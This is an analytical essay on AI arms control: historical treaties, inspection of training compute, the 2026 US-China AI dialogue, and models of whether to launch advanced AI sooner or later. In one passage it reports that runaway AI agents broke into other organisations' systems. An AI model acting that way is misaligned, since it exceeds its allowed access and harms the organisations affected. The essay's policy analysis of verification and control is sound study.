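An AI agreement would lack some of these advantages. A secret training run would be harder to notice than a gas attack on a battlefield. The threat of retaliation would also deter a state less if it expected breaking the agreement to put it permanently ahead.

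### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Geneva Protocol, since its members promised not to develop, make or keep biological weapons. But it had no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three sponsors, and it broke the agreement almost immediately. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug organisation that secretly worked on weapons, and at its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had little proof of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President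 Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The Soviet government cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention during détente, the friendliest phase of the Cold War until then, with no war or crisis forcing it to. It did so partly because some officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The chance of detection (*p* in the formula) was close to zero, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Much AI research has the same problem, which a peaceful world would not solve.

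### The hotline and New START

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington. To save time, he had his final offer read out on Moscow radio. The following June the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. Its first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Washington used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were only going to help the ship. Both governments kept the link and modernised it several times.

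A hotline takes nothing away from either side, so a crisis gives neither a reason to break the agreement, but either side can still refuse to answer. In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Chinese operator refused to connect the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to Mao Zedong. Beijing cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. These cases are a better guide to how an AI hotline with China would work than the US hotline with Moscow is.

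Unlike the biological weapons ban, New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, provided for inspections. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, and the two sides carried out more than 300 in all. They stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022, with the United States arming Ukraine, Russia refused to let the inspectors back. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but said that it would stay within the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty could be extended only once, which the two governments had already done, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The nuclear dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen does not yet replace it, because they set no timetable for binding talks on cutting arsenals, as elbalad.news' *اتفاق ثلاثي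 بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026) points out.

A war in a third country ended the inspections about three years before the limits lapsed, but as far as anyone has shown, neither side went far beyond the limits in that time. Each could watch the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite, and neither had much to gain from a few hundred extra warheads. An extra generation of AI might be worth far more, so an AI agreement would probably not survive as long without inspectors. The fixed expiry date also did harm, because keeping the limits required both governments to agree again when they were hardly cooperating on anything.

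### What inspectors could check

Building the most capable AI systems takes a great deal of computing, which is fairly easy to detect at that scale. The table gives rough times for two sizes of training run on Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

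| Chips | Power needed | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9 to 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 29 days |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | about 500 years | 5 years |

A site that draws 140 megawatts needs its own substation and large cooling plant, which satellites can photograph, but a thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse. To find those, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, which is feasible because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. But companies have already sold millions of chips, and smugglers move some of them. Counting the chips in a country also does not show who uses them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, when the US Commerce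 Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026, it included chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

Inspectors might also be able to check what a declared site is doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then pick a few chips at random and repeat small parts of the calculation to check the developer's account. If a developer secretly uses 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden run and inspectors check 90 chips at random, they have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>90</sup>) of finding at least one of those chips, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. The method assumes that nobody can falsify the chips' records, which engineers have not yet shown, and it cannot detect hidden chips.

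Other things seem out of reach:

- **Ideas.** A better training method fits in a notebook, and a researcher can test it on a small number of chips.
- **Finished models.** Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them onto portable drives and run the model somewhere else.
- **The difference between using and improving a model.** Reinforcement learning looks a lot like serving customers, since in both cases the model is working through tasks.
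- **Alignment.** Inspectors could confirm that a company had run its safety tests, but nobody has a test that proves a very capable system will stay under control.

War would make these agreements harder to maintain. Inspectors would be enemy citizens inside some of the country's most valuable buildings, and the armed forces would want the same computers for targeting and code-breaking. Automatic monitors in the chips might keep working after the inspectors had left, though a government could unplug them.

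### A slowdown, a halt, or victory first

*AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes a verified slowdown, in which AI development would continue more slowly while states checked each other's compliance. Governments would find this easier to accept than a ban, because companies could keep selling their products and nobody would have to give up advanced AI permanently.

I think the strongest objection to a slowdown is that a state could leave it and quickly gain an advantage, because the largest data centres keep running and their engineers stay in place. A state that left during a crisis could start a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations the same day and finish it in a month, if it had 100,000 of the chips in the table. Its rival would know this and would be tempted to leave first. The agreement would be more likely to last if leaving brought no quick advantage, for example if each side kept part of its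 chips in a neutral country, but governments would be reluctant to hand over chips they might need in a war.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to control it, has studied a complete halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by four members of its governance team, contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. That threshold seems to be set so low to keep unmonitored clusters from reaching the cap quickly, since 16 chips would need five years (see the table).

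A state that left such an agreement would need longer to catch up with the frontier, because it would have to recover its chips and rebuild its research teams. But the cap would protect less as methods improved. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years, which is under the cap. Progress would slow if researchers could run fewer experiments, and the draft treaty also bans some research to slow it further. Governments would have to enforce that ban, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can hide work that leaves few outward signs. The draft also allows members to act against a dangerous project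 by sabotage or, as a last resort, force, which could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to survive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if the race is close, any arms control around the arrival of superintelligence will be extremely unstable, because breaking out of an agreement is too easy and the gain from doing so too large. His plan therefore puts the American lead first and the safety regime second. His point about instability is a good one, and it corresponds to a very large *g* in the formula.

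However, a country can become that dominant only by building the systems a pause is supposed to delay, so it will already have taken much of the risk by the time it offers to stop. Rivals may also refuse the terms, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner's view depends on a lead in AI being far more decisive than the American nuclear monopoly was.

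### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have discussed nothing close to these proposals. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two slightly different official texts, each of which covers AI in three sentences. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and promised the next exchange "by November". Beijing used the term AI and, as in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), placed the next round in November.

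The U.S.-China terms do not restrict what either country may build, and they leave the channel vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or an AI-driven market crash would count, and who would communicate through the channel on each side.

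Chinese officials seem to see the gap too. The state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drawing partly on people involved in the Chinese side of the talks, listed what the November round should take up:

- a shared classification of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents a side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it does not
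- a place for AI in wider exchanges, with other countries taking part

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri, a critic of deregulation, went further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

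It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but the article appeared before that date. Trump and Xi did discuss AI at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

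Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they would still have to decide which operations count as major. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could break either promise without anyone outside its command centres knowing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on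 AI recommendations.

The incident channel has better prospects because it resembles the 1963 hotline. OpenAI's runaway agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not attacking. Washington had to give Moscow a similar assurance about its aircraft in 1967.

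The proposed AI incident alert channel between the US and China is vulnerable because the two governments have tied it to their trade talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it. But China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first AI dialogue took place within that round of trade talks, and the ministry intends to continue under the same arrangement. The trade truce expires in January, and the ministry threatened countermeasures after the new American chip rules. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could collapse with them, over a dispute unrelated to safety.

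Regular contact between trade officials may also help, since people who talk every month are more likely to pick up the telephone. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Before a crisis, the two sides seem able to set up at most a channel that is separate from the trade talks and staffed by both at all hours, with an agreed list of incidents. American and Soviet operators tested their line every hour, so they would have quickly noticed a failure.

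## Whether the argument favours building advanced AI sooner or later

Nobody can yet rely on laws or treaties to keep the great powers at peace or the leading developers careful. A careful developer might therefore want to finish advanced AI before conditions get worse. Whether that would be safer depends on how much another year of waiting would improve safety, and on how likely peace or caution is to break down during that year.

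### What a year's delay gains and loses

In the earlier formula for the risk of a launch, *s* is the risk under good conditions and *h* is the yearly hazard of a breakdown. Here *x* is the extra risk after a breakdown, and we assume that alignment research lowers the risk by *g* percentage points a year.

The risk of launching in year *n* is then

*s* − *gn* + *x* × [1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

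Waiting a year lowers the total risk only if *g*, the risk removed by another year of research, is greater than *hx*, the annual chance of a breakdown multiplied by the risk it would add. Suppose that a year of research removes 1 percentage point of risk and a breakdown would add 30. The two sides balance when *h* is 1/30, or 3.3% a year, which amounts to a 49% chance of a breakdown within twenty years. Someone who puts the hazard at 1% a year should want to wait, because the delay removes 1 point of risk and adds only 0.3. At 5%, the delay adds 1.5 points, more than the research removes, so launching now looks better.

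These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The gain of 1 point a year is a guess from 2022. The 30 points are invented, although they match the worked example in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the chance of a disaster rises from 40% to 70% when enmity doubles.

The break-even hazard for a single year of delay, 3.3%, can mislead people about a long delay. In this formula conditions can break down only once, so each further year of waiting adds a little less danger, while research keeps lowering the risk by a point a year. With a hazard of 5% a year, the total risk rises by about 2 points over the first eight years of delay, then falls, returning to its starting level after about eighteen years. A twenty-year delay breaks even at a hazard of 5.3% a year. So a person who expects conditions to fail fairly soon has reason to avoid a delay of five or ten years, but not necessarily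 a much longer one.

### Where the guess of one point a year comes from

McAleese needed a starting estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if somebody launched a superintelligence in 2022. He thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century assumes that humanity makes a serious effort. McAleese chose 50%, between the two.

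He then considered how fast research would lower it. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which slows progress. But their number is growing, and their experiments get more useful as AI systems become more like the ones that will eventually matter. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out and that it would therefore fall steadily by about 1 point a year, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. He called both figures very uncertain and hoped only to be within a factor of ten.

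Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough for McAleese's comparison with other threats to humanity's survival. Using Ord's estimates, he put the combined danger from asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics at about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from research. If those were the only other threats, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies are more dangerous, at about 8% for the century, but spread evenly that is 0.08 points a year, still much less than the gain from research. McAleese expected delay to stop being worthwhile once research slowed so much that it reduced risk by less each year than other new technologies added, and he advised against waiting for centuries.

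By his numbers, other catastrophes give little reason to hurry for a long time. A case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on the chance that war or carelessness will make the launch itself more dangerous, which he mentioned but did not estimate. An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is far too imprecise for that comparison, because the break-even hazard of 3.3% could then be as low as 0.33% or as high as 33%.

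### How the answer changes with the numbers

The table gives the break-even hazard for other values. Waiting a year lowers the risk if the true hazard is below the figure shown.

| Yearly gain from research | A breakdown adds 10 points | Adds 30 points | Adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 points | 5% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 1 point | 10% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 2 points | 20% | 6.7% | 4% |

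An annual chance of 0.5% to 2% seemed reasonable for a war between great powers. Eight of the twelve figures are 2% or higher, so in those cases the danger of war alone does not justify hurrying. It could if research is slow and a war would make AI much more dangerous, as in the top right of the table.

The fourth premise affects the calculation more than war does. A lapse in caution is probably more likely than a war in any given year, though one careless company may add less risk than a war would. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a war that would add 30 points of risk, an expected loss of 0.3 points a year. Suppose also that each of three leading developers has a 3% yearly chance of becoming careless. The chance that at least one does is about 9% a year, and if that adds 10 points, the expected loss is 0.9 points. The total loss of 1.2 points is slightly more than the 1 point gained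 from research, so launching now would be slightly safer. If a careless company added 5 points instead of 10, waiting would be safer. Nobody knows these figures well enough to tell whether launching now or waiting is safer.

Several features of the formula make hurrying look better than it should:

- **Recovery.** Wars end, and companies sometimes become careful again. If bad conditions had a 10% chance each year of turning good, a hazard of 3.3% would leave a 24% chance of bad conditions after twenty years, not 49%.
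- **Present conditions.** The formula starts from a world where conditions are good. If developers are already careless, as some critics believe, there is less left to lose by waiting and more to hope for.
- **Dangers that come with AI itself.** Delaying advanced AI also delays the danger of a preventive attack, so that danger should not count as a yearly cost of waiting.
- **The shape of progress.** If research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would gain 5 points from a starting level of 50%. At a hazard of 3.3%, waiting would then pay for about 22 years.

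On the other hand, the formula assumes that alignment research continues at the same speed after a breakdown. Governments at war would probably share less of this research and give it fewer computers, in which case a breakdown would do more harm than *x* allows for.

### Reasons to hurry

Scott Alexander's blog post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2022) begins by imagining oil companies and environmental campaigners as one community whose members go to the same parties. He thought AI was similar, because DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers, also had two of the biggest safety teams. Yet many people who worked on safety believed that the best hope was to delay superintelligence until someone knew how to align it. He understood why they might oppose the companies instead of cooperating with them, or push for rules burdensome enough to cripple the industry, as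 American restrictions had done to nuclear power.

He also gave reasons against a campaign, which Grace sums up. It would mainly slow down the careful American companies, so others would get ahead. Coordinating with the whole world seemed extremely hard. Safety researchers also had friends inside the companies, whose goodwill helped get safety taken seriously there.

The argument is strongest against one careful company stopping alone. A company that is six months ahead and stops for a year probably gives its lead to someone who will not use the time for testing. The argument is much weaker against a rule that slows everyone. It also depends on the careful companies being in front, which was easier to believe in 2022, before OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withdrew some of their promises.

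Alexander seems to have become less worried that safety rules would make the United States lose the race. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he has since argued that such rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. He thinks export controls on chips matter far more. The two positions are compatible, because a test that adds 1% to a company's expenses is very different from a year's halt.

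OpenAI's 2023 statement on AGI gave another reason to build it sooner. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early first AGI and a slow "takeoff" from it to much more powerful systems. They expected an early AGI to be "more amenable to coordination". They also expected there to be less spare computing power for it to use, so its successors would take longer to appear and people would have more time to learn by experiment how to make them safe.

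The point about coordination has some merit. Few companies can build the most capable systems today, and when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of several rivals supported him. Twenty developers would have found it harder to agree. But OpenAI sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim. Alexander's reply, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compares the statement to one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Readers might be pleased but still wonder whether ExxonMobil would keep its word. OpenAI's published principles no longer include its promise to help a careful rival.

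McAleese gives the most detailed version of the worry about spare computing power, which researchers call a hardware overhang. At first only a rich company or a state can afford to build superintelligence. As chips get cheaper, more organisations can, including some with no money for a safety team, and in the worst case anyone with a personal computer could. Small laboratories are also harder for inspectors to notice.

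Better methods have the same effect as cheaper chips. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 500 in six years, and a training run that costs $100 million today would cost around $200,000. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 23% to 45% when enmity is moderate and every team knows the others' capabilities. That is a large increase in risk to weigh against the benefit of six years of alignment research, if all the newcomers were in the race. But most of them would be building systems that the leaders had passed years before, unless the leaders had stopped.

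A company can reduce the overhang by spending heavily on computers and building AI as advanced as they allow, but then advanced AI arrives sooner. McAleese thought the net effect could easily be negative and that slowing hardware progress might be better. Demand for AI also pays for much of the new chip production, so hurrying probably increases the supply of computing power, which is the argument's reason for hurrying.

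### Reasons to wait

In her 2022 essay, partly a reply to Alexander, Grace doubts that AI developers are in an arms race in the usual sense. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys both players, which costs each of them 10 units. A player who builds alone now loses 1 unit on average, so holding back is better. But if the other player builds, a player loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back, so each does best by copying the other.

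With Grace's payoffs, both players always build if the chance of destruction is under 45%, and neither builds if it is over 90%. She admits that the payoffs are arbitrary, since human extinction is far worse than ten times the expense of a research project. If each player's payoff from destruction were −100 units, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a chance of about 8%. In a survey she cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. How bad people think a disaster would be can therefore determine whether they should join the race or avoid it.

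In a fuller model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work also helps its rival. Grace describes a case where the best choice is to put everything into safety and let the rival win, even though an unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of destroying the world, the rival spends nothing on safety, and the rival is more likely to use its victory badly. This is because half of the safety work carries over to the rival's system, and a fairly safe AGI built by the rival turns out better than an unsafe one built by the side that would use it well.

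This result depends heavily on rivals sharing research. American and Chinese scientists can still read much of each other's published work on safety. In a war, the share of safety research that reached the other side might fall close to zero. Grace's reason for letting the rival win would then no longer hold, so her argument for patience depends partly on peace.

She thinks even a year or two of delay could be very valuable. Each year adds some safety research and policy work, and relations between countries change often enough to bring new chances to cooperate. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did when the pandemic was spreading in February 2020. If people saw good evidence of danger during a one-year delay, they might agree to a longer one.

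Her point about changing relations applies to both conditions, because people who argue for hurrying tend to consider only how the conditions could get worse. In 2026, New START expired and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the United States and China also started an AI dialogue, and the leading American companies began to discuss slowing down together. In a verified slowdown like the one in *AI 2040*, people would use the delay to improve the conditions as well as to do research.

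Grace was not certain of any of this. She listed reasons why speed might be safer, such as smoother and less surprising AI progress, but thought each could favour either speeding up or slowing down. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI would be good. Her main complaint was that people had dismissed the idea without thinking about it.

On these figures, the risk of war is hard to use as a reason for speeding up AI development. In the first example, with a 1% chance of war each year, finishing five years earlier would avoid about 1.5 percentage points of extra risk from war. It would also forgo a 5-point reduction in risk from alignment research, not counting any added risk from rivals who speed up in response.

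### Bostrom's short pause at the end

A year of delay may be worth more at some times than at others. Bostrom's 2026 advice to approach AGI quickly and then pause briefly is based on that idea.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left without it, and would have about 1,400 if it cured ageing and didn't kill everyone. On these figures, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that chance would have to be below 33%.

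If launch can be delayed in the model, the main loss from waiting is that people keep dying of other causes, at 2.5% a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If research removes half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it removes only 1% each year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths.

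He then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developer has not released it widely. He expects a burst of progress at the start of this phase because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. His illustrative rates of progress are 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, with much slower progress after that.

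At those rates, a starting risk of 50% falls to 35% within four months and to 26% after 1.3 years. The best pause is 1.3 years in several of Bostrom's scenarios and 3.6 months in others. He assumed that progress would slow at exactly those points, so the models show why a late pause would be valuable if there is such a burst of progress, but not how long it should be. He also finds that a developer that could choose should often move through the first phase to the second as quickly as possible.

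These models represent war only as a higher death rate. When Bostrom doubles the yearly chance of dying from the moment AGI becomes possible, the best pause shortens a little or stays the same. For example, with a starting risk of 80% and AGI five years away, the best pause falls from 2.2 years to 1.3. He does not model war making the launch more dangerous, which is the effect that matters for the second premise.

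The case for a late pause still holds when that effect is added. If a breakdown would add 30 points and the hazard is 2% a year, a pause of 1.3 years loses less than 1 point and, at Bostrom's rates, gains about 24. Even if the hazard rose to 20% a year because the powers feared each other most during the pause, the loss would be only about 8 points. The harder problem is that a rival may be only a few months behind. Bostrom likes a pause in which the front-runner uses up its lead, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself, but he admits that close competition leaves little room for one. He suggests that if two countries were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

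Bostrom points out that decision-makers also have to be willing to act on test results. In another version of his model, researchers run tests during the pause, and the best plan is to launch if the results are good and wait if they are not, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. His advice therefore depends on peace and caution most during the last year or two, and following it leaves less time to strengthen them.

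### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would damage the very conditions that a pause is supposed to use:

- Governments pause too early, people decide that it was pointless, and they refuse to pause when it would help.
- An exemption for national security moves the work from companies to the armed forces, where fewer outsiders can see it.
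- Countries accuse each other of cheating on an agreement, and the dispute turns into a conflict.
- Chips and methods keep improving during the pause, and AI then leaps ahead when it ends.
- A pause that was meant to be brief becomes permanent, and humanity never gets the benefits.

Some pauses in technology have been short, and others have become permanent. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules within about two years. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government suspended the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months, but they never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Grace doubts that AI research would stop forever, and the amount of money involved supports her view.

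Most of these dangers apply to pauses that governments impose, and fewer apply to a front-runner that uses its lead for testing. They are stronger reasons to design a pause well and time it late than to speed up, since a race can also move AI into military hands and make governments suspicious of each other.

### Whose interests count

Häggström objects that Bostrom's models include only people alive today. He finds this surprising because Bostrom did much to persuade others to care about people in the far future. In 2003, Bostrom argued that very long delays could be worth accepting if they made extinction less likely. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left future generations for later work. Häggström replies that writers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when they may not get the chance to publish the rest.

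Häggström also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He thinks most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström has no survey to support his guess about people's answers, and it is unclear how anyone would organise a worldwide vote. Still, a company that launched based on Bostrom's calculation would put billions of people at risk without their consent.

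If future generations matter as much as people alive now, deaths from old age are no longer the main reason to build advanced AI soon, because humanity survives them. The main remaining reasons are the danger from other technologies, which is small on McAleese's figures, and the chance that conditions for a safe launch will get worse.

### When a twenty-year horizon matters

How much conditions can decay depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. McAleese cited a forecast of even odds of AGI by 2041 from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. By July 2026 the site's forecast for the first general AI system had moved to October 2032, and its forecast for a weaker kind of general AI was August 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without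 human involvement by the end of 2028.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Part of the gap between these forecasts and shorter ones comes from the institute's demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The dates may also move earlier, because the institute said recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

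The table shows the chance of a great-power war before each date, assuming an annual risk of 0.5% or 2%. It also shows how much that chance would add to the risk of the launch if a war made the launch 30 percentage points more dangerous.

| Advanced AI arrives in | Chance of war first | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% to 4% | 0.3 to 1.2 points |
| 2032 | 3% to 11% | 0.9 to 3.4 points |
| 2050 | 11% to 38% | 3.4 to 12 points |

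If advanced AI is two years away, the risk of a war before then is small, and hurrying could reduce it by about one percentage point at most. Developers could still become less cautious in that time, since Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than two and a half years. But a developer worried about that has more to gain from firm rules for the final months of development than from finishing a few months earlier.

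The twenty-year horizon matters much more if the later forecasts are right, or if governments agree on a long halt when advanced AI is close. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would have to last until someone solved the alignment problem, which McAleese guesses could take fifty years. If the chance of a great-power war is 1% a year, the chance of one in that time is about 39%. Supporters of a long halt therefore need to explain what would happen to it in a war, far more than supporters of a pause of a few months do.
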